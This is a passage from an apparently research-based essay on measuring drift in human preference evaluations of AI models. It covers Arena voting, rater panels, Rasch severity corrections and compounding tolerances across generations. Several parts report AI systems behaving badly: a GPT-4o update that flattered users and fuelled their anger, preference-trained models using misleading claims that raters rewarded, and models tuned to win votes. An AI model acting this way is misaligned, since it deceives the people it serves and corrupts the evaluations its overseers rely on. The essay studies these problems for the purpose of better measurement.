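If votes on all pairs of models become harsher at the same time, some pairs can serve as a reference for the rest. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 frozen models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes in "both are bad" votes from frozen pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those changes from the votes on the model's own pairs.

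Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise, and the average change was 1.40 points a month. Anyone tracking one of those 17 models alone would have concluded that it was getting worse. After the correction, the average change was 0.19 points a month, with three models still showing a significant rise and one showing a significant fall.

The correction removes whatever affects all pairs alike, including harder prompts, a new page layout or a real change in what people want. It is useful for cleaning up a chart, but its success is not evidence that the voters changed and the prompts didn't. Since human intent is a verdict at a stated time, a developer needs one chart by the old standard and one by the current standard. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both.

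Arena's overall figures show why one measure is not enough. Based on the ratings, a typical model from the August 2024 battles would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. Both measures are accurate, but the ratings show large progress while the rejection rate shows none.

Visitors seem to have grown more satisfied in more recent data. Gostev reports that in battles between the top 25 models, visitors rejected both answers 17–20% of the time before reasoning models appeared, about 12% after OpenAI released o1, and about 9% in the latest period. The models in these battles change, and he notes that prompts and expectations have changed too. Models may have begun to improve faster than standards rise, or standards may have stopped rising. Repeating the frozen-pair analysis on votes since August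 2024 could distinguish between these explanations.

### Retired models and changing prompts

Relative votes avoid the problem of rising standards, but a rating built from them still depends on when each model competed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that retiring models while the prompts change distorts the remaining models' ratings. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on Arena and had asked the organisers why one of its models appeared so rarely.

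Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Over a similar period, 205 of 243 public models almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena's code officially listed only 47 as retired.

To see what this could do, they simulated four models, A to D, and two types of task. Each pair of models had a different win rate on each type. B, for example, beat D 90% of the time on the first type and 20% on the second. The simulation ran 1,000 battles mostly on the first type, then 1,000 mostly on the second. In one version all four models stayed throughout, and in the other D retired halfway. Retiring D put A and D lower in the final order, and B and C higher, than when all four stayed.

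Suppose that B and D meet equally often in both halves of the battles, and that visitors ask about only one type of task in the first half and only another in the second. If D stays for both halves, B wins 55% of their battles overall, a lead of 35 rating points. If D leaves after the first half, B's win rate against D stays at 90%, a lead of 382 points, because B keeps the credit for beating D at a task that visitors no longer ask about.

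Singh and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the ranking without retirement the true one. That ranking averages over old and new tasks, and a visitor today might care only about the new ones. When models have different strengths, no single order is correct, and ratings depend on the mix of prompts. The simulation's invented win rates are also extreme, so it shows that retirement can reorder a leaderboard, but not how much retirement has distorted Arena's.

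In another simulation, with seven models, limiting which pairs could meet put four of them in the wrong rank. The Bradley–Terry formula can place two models that never met on one scale only if a chain of battles connects them and, however the models are split into two groups, each group has won at least one battle against the other. If generation 10 arrives after every opponent of generation 0 has gone, the rating gap between the two generations depends entirely on battles involving the models in between.

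Arena published a reply that disputes several of the study's claims. In it, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and now does so on its public list, but it did not answer the argument about retirement. Since July 2025, Arena has reweighted battles so that frequently shown models don't dominate the calculation. This balances the existing votes but can't show how a retired model would do on today's prompts.

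### Models tuned to win votes

Developers can also shape their models to suit Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions of Meta's models on Arena in the first three months of 2025, before the release of Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best one gets a higher score, partly through luck in the votes and partly by picking the version that voters actually prefer.

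Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says that this gain vanishes as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but Arena objects that this depends on how much they assumed the versions differed. That is correct, and the part of the gain that comes from real differences between versions isn't luck. In a real trial, two versions of one Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, although the margins of error overlapped. Arena regards helping companies find their best model as a benefit of testing. For drift, this is the selection loop described at the start, in which Arena's visitors do the selecting and each generation moves towards what they reward in a short comparison.

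The developer and blogger Simon Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing the unpublished scores. Arena now labels scores from anonymous pre-release tests "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. It also requires companies that announce a model on Arena before releasing it to confirm in writing that they will release the same model.

Training on Arena's conversations may also help. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. Their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Arena points out that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't measure human votes. A gain this large would probably show up in votes too, but nobody in this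 dispute has tested that.

Style is a simpler route to votes. Goedecke, a blogger, recalls that GPT-4o mini once outranked Claude models that he considered clearly better, and that Arena introduced "style control" in 2024 in response. This adds terms for length and formatting to the rating formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (A's rating − B's rating) + weight × (difference in style)

The fit estimates the weight from the votes, so a model no longer gains rating points just because its answers are long or full of headings. If a new generation's lead shrinks sharply under style control, much of that lead came from presentation. The control covers only listed features, so it wouldn't catch the confident tone in the earlier toy examples, and voters who like confident answers would keep rewarding it.

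### Running the comparison

A developer with enough users can run such votes on its own service and avoid most of these problems.

1. Keep several old models in rotation, preferably ones with stored weights. Run them with the same system prompt and settings throughout, and log the length of their answers to detect accidental changes.
2. Pair models at random and hide their names. Each new generation should meet the old ones directly, on the prompts that users are sending now.
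3. Ask two questions about every pair: which answer is better, and whether each answer is acceptable. Arena's four buttons force voters to choose between these, so a vote of "both are bad" hides which answer they preferred.
4. Judge progress between generations by the share of direct votes that the new one wins. Lee's rule gives the number of votes this takes.
5. Correct the rejection rate with frozen pairs that don't include the model in question. Suppose voters rejected both answers 20% of the time when generation 3 met a reference model in January, and 22% of the time when generation 4 met it in July. If rejections on other frozen pairs rose by 10 points over the same months, generation 4 would have had a rate of about 12% by January's standard.
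6. Recalculate the whole series whenever the filters or the formula change, and publish the raw and corrected figures together.

The correction needs about 1,360 votes a month on frozen pairs to estimate a 17% rejection rate to within 2 percentage points. The corrected change in step 5 combines four such estimates, which gives a margin of about 4 points. The true margin is wider because verdicts also shift together from week to week. When Chen and colleagues allowed for these shifts, the standard error of their main estimate more than doubled.

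Subtraction works badly when the rates are very different. If voters reject a strong pair only 5% of the time, subtracting 10 percentage points gives a negative rate, so the developer should adjust in log-odds instead.

Users keep sending new prompts to frozen models, so a change in what they ask can look like a change in voters' standards. Chen and colleagues suggest showing voters stored prompts with stored answers as a stricter reference. Because the prompts and answers stay the same from year to year, any change in the verdicts has to come from the voters or from what they know.

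## Keeping a panel of human raters constant

Verdicts on stored answers can change from one year to the next because the raters are different people or because the same people have changed their minds. An open website has little control over this because anyone can vote. A developer who recruits a panel, a group of raters to keep and re-test over the years, can choose to hold constant the people, how they are recruited and trained, or their agreement with reference items that already have settled scores.

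### People, recruitment or calibration

Keeping the same raters gives the most direct comparison, because the developer can compare each rater's new votes with their old ones. But some raters will leave, and those who stay might judge differently from those who left. If a fifth of a 40-person panel left every year, about 20 would remain after three years. The remaining raters also learn from the work. Someone who has read thousands of chatbot answers notices stock phrases that most users don't, so the panel slowly becomes less like the users it represents.

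Recruiting new people by the same rule avoids both problems. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, used a specific rule to recruit 34 raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. All were in the United States, held the site's "Master" status, and had completed more than 1,000 approved tasks with an approval rate above 95%. Another team could apply the same rule in 2029, but the pool of people who meet it will have changed, and Amazon may have changed its criteria for Master status.

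The rule for excluding bad work matters as much as the rule for recruiting raters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared how people and language models judge whether "they" means one person or several, had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers. A looser filter would have produced a different panel from the same recruits.

Testing organisations rely heavily on calibration. The National Center for Education Statistics runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks what American pupils know. For each question, specialists choose training examples, practice sets and qualifying sets from 200 sample responses. Before scoring complex questions, scorers must mark a qualifying set that already has scores. Supervisors then re-read about 5% of each scorer's work. In 2022, 231 scorers marked about 1.5 million reading responses this way.

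| Held constant | Cost | Dropout | Practice effects | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people | Payments to keep members, plus reserves | Panel shrinks, and those who stay may be unusual | Strong | Members' tastes and knowledge change |
| Recruitment and training | New recruits and new training each time | No effect, since newcomers replace everyone | Weak | The pool behind the rule changes |
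| Calibration to reference items | Choosing and scoring the items, and testing every rater | Newcomers can join once they qualify | Raters may memorise items that come up often | Reference scores go out of date |

Calibration can keep scoring steady for years. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes 2019 research in which essay scoring became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the combined effect on a student's result was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. In an English essay collection that Sunkavalli used, two trained people differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the language-model judges were spread over 15–33% of it.

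Panels for AI evaluation rarely get this much training. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) contrasts the large pools of career scorers in educational testing with the crowdworkers and temporary experts who label AI outputs. In a small pool, a few unusual raters can shift the result.

New recruits show what people of a certain kind want now. A calibrated panel is trained to reproduce old verdicts, so it can't show that people would now give different ones. Calibration is therefore best for factual criteria, such as whether a source supports a claim. For preferences, a sensible compromise is to replace about a quarter of the panel each year, so that most raters remain from the year before.

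### Mixing old answers with new ones

Raters can't reliably report whether their standards have changed, but they can score old answers again without knowing which ones are old. TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, does this in every cycle. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) explains that scorers in 2023 re-scored 200 responses from the previous cycle for each question that carried over. The re-scoring was part of the main scoring, every scorer of those questions had to take part, and the scoring guides stayed the same. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* reports on reading responses from 2012 that scorers marked again eight years later, in 2020.

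The old and new scores will never match perfectly, so the developer needs a benchmark for agreement. According to NCES, agreement should approach 100% on a simple two-point mathematics question, while 60% is acceptable on a six-point essay. Agreement between the old and new scores should be close to the agreement between two raters in the earlier year. If two raters matched on 62% of essays then and the current panel matches the old scores on 60%, scoring has changed little. NCES's *t statistics* describes a further check, which compares average scores and flags questions whose scoring has shifted.

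The stored answers also need to be a fair sample. Suppose raters accept a certain type of borderline answer half the time. If a developer re-tests 100 such answers that the first panel happened to accept, an unchanged panel will accept about 50 of them and look much harsher than before. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that the way answers are sampled can badly distort both exact agreement and the t statistic. Reweighting the sample corrects the expected values, but the usual margins of error may still be wrong. Choosing the stored answers at random from everything the first panel scored avoids most of these problems.

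Re-scoring stored answers costs little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), experienced evaluators from Prolific earned £15 an hour and took about three minutes per item, which is about 75p an item. At that rate, having three raters each re-score 200 answers costs about £450, plus the platform's fees.

### Separating harsh raters from poor answers

Average scores mix the quality of the answers with the severity of the people who happened to score them. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989 and educational testers use widely, estimates the two separately. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use,

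ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives an answer the score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below. θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to score well on a criterion such as accuracy, and ρ is the rater's severity. τₖ is how reluctant the rater is to move from k − 1 to k, which shows whether the rater avoids the ends of the scale. If one rater's severity is 1 unit higher than another's, the stricter rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are about 2.7 times lower for every answer.

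Raters don't have to agree for the model to work. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that two people of very different severity should give different scores to the same comment, and that each only has to be consistent. When a rater's scores fit the model badly, *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating the misfit as information about the rater or the questions rather than adjusting the model to remove it.

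Suppose raters say whether each answer is acceptable, and the year 4 panel scores new answers mixed with stored ones. If it accepts fewer of the stored answers than an earlier panel did, it is harsher.

| Answers | Accepted by year 1 panel | Accepted by year 4 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 (stored) | 70% | 55% |
| Generation 4 (new) | not available | 65% |

A developer who compared each generation's first scores would see a fall from 70% to 65%. With a yes/no question, a single criterion and answers of equal quality within a generation, the model reduces to

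ln(share accepted / share rejected) = quality − severity

If the year 1 panel's severity is set to 0, the rest follows:

1. The quality of generation 1 is ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85.
2. The year 4 panel's severity is 0.85 − ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.65.
3. The quality of generation 4 is ln(0.65 / 0.35) + 0.65 = 1.27.
4. The year 1 panel would have accepted 1 / (1 + e^−1.27), or 78%, of generation 4's answers.

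Acceptance rose by 8 points by the original standard. The year 4 votes are enough to show that generation 4 is better, since one panel judged both generations, but the year 1 votes are needed to show how much the standard changed. With 200 answers in each group and one vote per answer, the quality difference of 0.42 has a margin of error of about 0.40, so the improvement is barely distinguishable from chance.

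The correction assumes that the panel became equally harsh on old and new answers. Raters who had tired of a mannerism in generation 1's answers would mark down only those answers. The order of the answers can matter too, because an old answer may look worse straight after an excellent new one, which would make the panel seem harsher than it is. Giving some raters batches of only old answers would expose this effect. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, criticise the usual models for assuming that raters' severity and consistency don't depend on what they have just scored. They add terms for the influence of the previous item and for gradual changes such as learning and fatigue.

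The model also needs raters who scored both old and new answers, which the earlier harm ratings of GPT-4o and GPT-5 lacked. A developer can't simply fit the model to each year's ratings separately, because each fit sets its own zero point. If a whole panel became harsher, its average severity could still come out as 0 every year. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model separately to human and machine raters of summaries, which is reasonable for studying each group.

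Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 human ratings that OpenAI had released. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 19 sources, including language models and people, on four qualities. Two raters of the same summary gave exactly the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but most raters gave the top score of 7 very often, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe.

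T5, which was trained on examples rather than human preferences, had the highest raw average rating of the language models. After adjustment for rater effects, two OpenAI models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The new top-ranked model had been scored by several severe raters, including one who rarely used the ends of the scale.

This is a proof of concept, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge, and the new ranking needs confirming. They fitted the model to each of the 19 sources separately, because a single model of all the sources couldn't be estimated. Unless something links the zero points of these fits, comparing the sources' average quality is risky. Many of the summaries also had only one rater. For new studies, they recommend three to five raters per answer, with raters overlapping across answers.

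### Raters who use AI themselves

A panel can't act as an independent check if its members pass on a chatbot's opinion. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of 100 who had paid crowdworkers to write free text, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models for writing.

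Those figures count people or studies with at least one use of AI. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of submissions made with AI help. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they had used it for only 1% of submissions, and that rate did not rise over three years. Most of these workers also used other AI services, which the study couldn't observe, so the true rate may be higher.

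If 1% of a panel's votes came from a chatbot, those votes could change an agreement rate by at most 1 percentage point. The average may be misleading for a small panel, though, because the top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the chatbot-assisted submissions, and one such worker could stay on a panel for years. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid studies, and much AI evaluation work is of that kind.

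Checking the text of responses would miss most AI-assisted submissions, because more than half involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector does not screen. Subjective responses such as preferences were involved in 55% of assisted submissions. Workers also had little reason to fear losing pay, since they were paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly banned AI.

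*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Those who saw a language model's suggestions worked no faster, but they felt more confident and chose labels closer to the model's. When the researchers tested models against these labels, accuracy on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. If raters consult a model related to the model or judge under test, their labels will drift with it and the gap between human and machine will seem to shrink.

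*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) banned AI use, blocked known browser agents, flagged people who copied text from the page, and excluded those who failed two of three attention checks in a batch of 30 posts. With a long-running panel, the developer can also look for suspicious patterns in each rater's work over many sessions. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, removing the top 5% of workers would have cut the rate of assistance from 1.0% to 0.4%.

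Some studies let raters use AI tools. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* allowed its raters to look things up with them, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely. This may be the only practical way to check difficult answers, but it makes the ratings depend on the tool as well as the people. If the tool improves between two tests, the panel will too, so the record needs to name the tool and its version.

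### Answers that raters can't assess

Attentive, unaided raters may still reward answers that only seem good. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after preference training. After training, more than 80% of its answers got the evaluators' top rating, a 48% increase that a panel giving such ratings would have recorded as progress. But when the model advised shoppers in tests, it more often used all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked, including unverified claims and statements that are true but deceptive.

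People's preferences can also be less settled than their recorded labels suggest. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 Prolific workers to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. In four trials each, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One worker had correctly chosen an answer explaining that "morning star" refers to the planet Venus. Shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

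Wu's participants also matched the existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Random errors still cancel out over many votes, but written explanations are a poor check on whether a rater judged carefully. Poor memory does help blind re-scoring, since people who forget a choice within moments are unlikely to remember it a year later.

Some tasks are too hard for the panel, and raters who claim expertise may not be competent. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, locally recruited annotators were more accurate than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English.

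Even a constant panel can miss more errors as models improve, because the remaining mistakes become harder to find. Suppose 10% of generation 1's answers contain a serious error and raters catch 80% of those errors. If 20% of generation 6's answers contain one but raters catch only 40%, they report errors in 8% of answers both times, although the true rate has doubled. A developer can detect this by mixing in answers with known errors and tracking how many the panel catches. The errors should resemble those of the newest generation, since raters who spot an old model's obvious mistakes may still miss subtle ones. If the panel misses too many, the developer needs to use specialists, give raters more time per answer, or split answers into smaller claims that raters can check one by one.

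### Whose standard counts

When a competent panel's standard changes, the developer has to decide which standard to measure against. On Arena, voters became harsher on unchanged models, but in the loop that Wei and colleagues model, people come to like what models give them. Users' preferences there are a list of numbers, which changes after every round of training:

new preferences = (1 − β) × old preferences + β × average features of the new model's outputs

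β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast users adapt. If the model trains only on outputs that users picked, there are as many possible end states as there are outputs, and the starting point decides which output takes over.

One experiment used simulated users with β = 0.01 and an image generator that could draw ten kinds of object. When users started out preferring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data in each round, the ten kinds stayed roughly equal from either starting point.

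With β at 0.01, 20 rounds can replace at most 18% of the users' original preferences. The takeovers therefore came mostly from selection by users who already had a strong preference, so the experiment is weaker evidence about changing tastes. The 90% figure is also specific to this setup. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data leads to a single end state, but at the experiment's settings their proof applies only if picked outputs make up less than about one in ten billion training examples. They note that these conditions assume the worst case.

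Choosing the reference data also means choosing a standard, because the data determines which end state the system reaches. In another test, the goal was to keep each of four kinds of object above 8% of the output. Evenly mixed photographs failed when they made up half of the training data and succeeded when they made up 80%. A mix weighted towards the four kinds needed to be only 33% of the training data to succeed, at two thirds of the cost.

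One reason to keep the original standard is that the first panel gave its verdicts before the later models could influence anyone. Users in Wei and colleagues' loop, for example, end up equally content with only aeroplanes or only cats. A fixed standard also makes a trend measurable. Shepard (2022), in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, states the principle for school tests: "to measure change, assessments must stay the same."

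Nobody can ask the year 1 panel about a model from year 10, so a developer has to reconstruct the panel's judgments, either with a severity correction like the one above or by training new raters on the old guide. A severity correction can adjust for raters who are harsher overall, but not for a change in which qualities people value.

The argument for using the current standard is that a model serves people now, and people may have changed their minds for good reasons. Raters who have learned that chatbots invent citations judge confident answers better than they used to. An old standard can also miss real improvement. Shepard warns that a test which doesn't follow changes in its subject may fail to detect pupils' progress. Similarly, a scoring guide from when chatbots only wrote text doesn't cover whether a newer model completed a task.

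Shepard prefers to revise tests gradually, on the view that comparisons between neighbouring tests matter more than comparisons over decades. For measuring drift, the long-range comparisons matter more, because the change at each step may be too small to notice. A standard that developers revise slightly with every generation can drift along with the models, as the judge did in the earlier toy table.

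Reporting both standards avoids having to choose, and NAEP has done this since the 1990s. When its content changed to test more complex reasoning, it started new trend lines and kept the old test running as a separate Long-Term Trend assessment. According to NCES's *Handbook of Survey Methods*, the two have different frameworks and separate published results. Maintaining an old standard takes money and persistence. The National Assessment Governing Board's *The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) Long-Term Trend Symposium* (2017) records that budget constraints had postponed the long-term test from 2016 to 2020 and then to 2024. NCES still ran it in 2020, after an eight-year gap.

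In the worked example, the developer would report that generation 4 is acceptable 65% of the time by the current standard and 78% by the year 1 standard. A score that rises by the old standard and falls by the new one suggests that people expect more. A score that falls by the old standard and stays steady by the new one is more worrying, because that would happen if people had adapted to the model. It could also mean that the old standard was mistaken.

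Showing the same answers to people who have rarely used chatbots would be a better test than asking raters why they changed their minds, since Wu's participants readily explained choices they had never made. If these people agree with the year 1 panel, exposure to the models is a likely cause of the change. If they agree with the current panel, the cause is probably something else, although people who rarely use chatbots may also differ from regular users in age, work and many other ways.

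## Adding up small changes over many generations

A developer with a steady panel still has to choose which earlier model to compare a new one with. Comparing it with the model it will replace is the natural choice and helps in deciding whether to release an update. But it is a poor way to find drift, because the change from one model to the next may be too small to detect.

In the earlier toy case, a judge over-rates answers of type B, and B's share of the output rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round and to 73% after ten. Suppose the developer knows that the old share was exactly 50%, accepts a 5% rate of false alarms and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change. The developer then needs about 3,100 sampled outputs to detect the change after one round, but only about 40 to detect it after ten.

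A developer who samples 500 outputs from each generation and compares each generation with the one before it has about a 12% chance of flagging any one step. Over ten steps, the developer can expect roughly one flagged step, which is easy to dismiss as chance. Comparing the same samples from generations 0 and 10 directly would detect the 23-point gap almost every time.

The steps also shrink as the total grows. By round 30, B makes up 95% of the answers, and the latest round has added only half a percentage point, which would take about 17,000 outputs to detect. Ferbach and colleagues similarly proved that each round raises the average of exp(reward) by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(reward), so the guaranteed increase shrinks as the outputs become alike. A stepwise test can therefore be most reassuring when drift is nearly complete.

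Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, observed this pattern in text. Eight small open models wrote continuations of human prompts, and all eight then trained on the pooled results. Each round of training started from the original weights, so only the text carried changes forward. Liu and Han counted 20 common function words, such as "the" and "of", in every generation's output.

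| Generation | Function words per 1,000 | Change from previous generation | Change from generation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 211 | – | – |
| 1 | 154 | −57 | −57 |
| 3 | 95 | −20 | −116 |
| 5 | 78 | −5 | −133 |
| 7 | 76 | −1 | −135 |
| 10 | 74 | 0 | −137 |

A team that began stepwise testing at generation 6 would have called the series stable. No judge picked the texts in this loop, although a filter removed repetitive ones. The sampling settings discouraged repeated words, which probably helped push out words like "the". The count measures style, not human intent, but it shows how far a series can drift before the change between generations becomes too small to notice.

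Commercial release lines move less smoothly. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive releases from each of four open model lines on the same questions. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 points per release, against 2.2 points expected from chance alone, and nearly half of the moves were downward. On a test of truthfulness, Gemma fell from 44.8% to 35.2% and then to 29.7%. A rule that allowed a 10-point fall per release would have passed both steps and missed the total loss of 15 points. Qwen rose by 8.8 points and then fell by 26.6, so comparing each release with the previous one is still useful for locating sudden changes. The releases also differed in training data and sometimes in size, so the figures can't show what caused the changes.

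### Tolerances that compound

Developers usually allow a new model to score slightly worse than its predecessor, because if they required it to be at least as good on every measure, noise alone would block half of all releases. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points per generation, the rate at which people accept a model's answers could fall from 90% to 70% over ten generations without any model failing a check.

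Medical researchers use the term biocreep for the gradual loss of effectiveness across successive treatments. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the current one by more than an agreed margin. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment* says that regulators typically want the new drug to keep at least half of the old one's effect. If each successful drug becomes the comparator for the next, two such steps could leave a quarter of the original effect. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about stents and valves that researchers test only against the previous generation.

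Careless testing makes a worse model more likely to pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a worse drug acceptable can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%, because the switching makes the two groups look more alike. Inattentive raters have a similar effect on a test of models, because their random votes pull the result towards an even split.

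The remedy is to set one tolerance for the whole series and measure drift from generation 0. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the original trials against placebo. In its guidance, the US regulator, the FDA, asks medical device makers to compare every modified device with the version it last cleared, rather than with the previous modification, and to apply for new clearance once the cumulative effect is large enough. But each clearance sets a new baseline, so a device could still drift far over several clearances.

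The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), for general-purpose AI models, has a stricter rule. A developer can skip part of the risk assessment for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have gone through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code appeared. A model that skipped part of the assessment this way can't serve as a reference for later models.

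### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose 1,000 people vote between each generation and its predecessor, so each win rate has a margin of error of 3.1 points. To estimate how generation 10 compares with generation 0, the developer adds up the ten leads over 50%, and their independent errors combine to a margin of about 9.8 points. If 1,000 people vote directly between the two generations, the margin is only 3.1 points, and the developer needs only a tenth of the votes.

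Matching the precision of the direct vote would take 10,000 votes at every step, or 100,000 in all. In general, a chain of k equal steps needs k² times as much data as a direct comparison. *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* gives the two-step case, in which four trials match the precision of one head-to-head trial.

Chance errors partly cancel, but consistent ones add up in full. If voters favour each new model by half a point because its style is fresh, ten steps produce 5 points of false progress. Errors don't accumulate this way when one frozen judge scores every generation once on the same questions. The steps then sum exactly to the difference between the first and last generations' scores, because each score in between is added once and subtracted once.

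Testing organisations face the same problem when they link each year's exam to an earlier one. *Scale Drift in Equating on a Test That Employs Cut Scores* (Puhan, 2007) warns that errors may accumulate along such chains until scores from different periods are no longer comparable. *A Comparison of Raw-to-Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single- and Multiple-Linking* (Liu, Guo and Dorans, 2014) recommends linking each new exam to several old ones. Similarly, a developer can have each generation compete with generation 0 and at least one other stored model.

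Preferences may also form a cycle. For example, among three equal groups of voters, one might rank generation 2 above 1 above 0, another 1 above 0 above 2, and the third 0 above 2 above 1. Generation 1 then beats generation 0 with two thirds of the votes, and generation 2 beats generation 1 by the same margin. From these results, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that generation 2 will beat generation 0 80% of the time, but generation 2 wins only a third of the votes. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the formula can't represent such cycles, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports them in the verdicts of a language-model judge.

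Comparing several generations with generation 0 can reveal a drift that no single comparison shows. A cumulative sum, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses on simulated data, subtracts a small allowance from each deviation and adds up what remains. Suppose five generations score 1, 3, 2, 4 and 3 points below generation 0, each with a margin of error of 5 points. With an allowance of 1 point, the running total is 0, 2, 3, 6 and then 8, so an alarm set at 7 goes off at generation 5. Because an error in generation 0's score would affect all five comparisons, generation 0 needs the largest sample.

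### When the newer model wins on ability

The main weakness of the direct comparison is that a much newer model is usually more capable, so it can win the vote while serving human intent less well. Suppose the log-odds of a vote are the sum of a skill term and a term for how well the answer does what the person wanted. If generation 10 gains 0.6 on skill and loses 0.4 on intent, it wins 55% of the votes. On tasks that both models perform equally well, it would win only 40%.

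Users can prefer a newer version even when it is no more capable. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in tests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, held ability almost constant by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. All four versions scored 53–54% on a general-knowledge test. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first still answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable version. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one version each. They rated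 the accuracy-first version lowest for both satisfaction and respect, where it scored 3.66 out of 5 against 4.47 for the most agreeable version.

Participants may have disliked that version's tone rather than its accuracy, since the instructions changed both, and nobody compared two versions side by side. People also don't always vote for the more agreeable answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred answers in three human preference datasets were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the difference was often largest where agreeing was appropriate.

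One way to separate ability from intent is to test on tasks that both models can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish what a model can do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and wrote deliberately easy questions so that failures would reflect tendencies. More ability never hurts, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. An example is the choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average payoff, a reckless model picks the last, and an overcautious one picks the first. The chance of success is therefore highest inside a band:

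P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − lower limit)) × σ(a(upper limit − θ))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry formula, θ is the model's tendency, and a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits. If the questions are easy for both generation 0 and generation 5, a change in θ between them is a change in tendency. In the experiments, values of θ from one set of questions predicted behaviour on others. GPT-4.1 set the limits for each question, but a developer measuring human intent should have people set them.

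Easy tasks have other limits. If the developer picks tasks because generation 0 happened to succeed on them, and then reuses those answers, the comparison favors generation 0, so both models should produce new answers. More importantly, easy tasks leave out work that only the new model can do, such as running a long project unaided, where drift could do the most damage.

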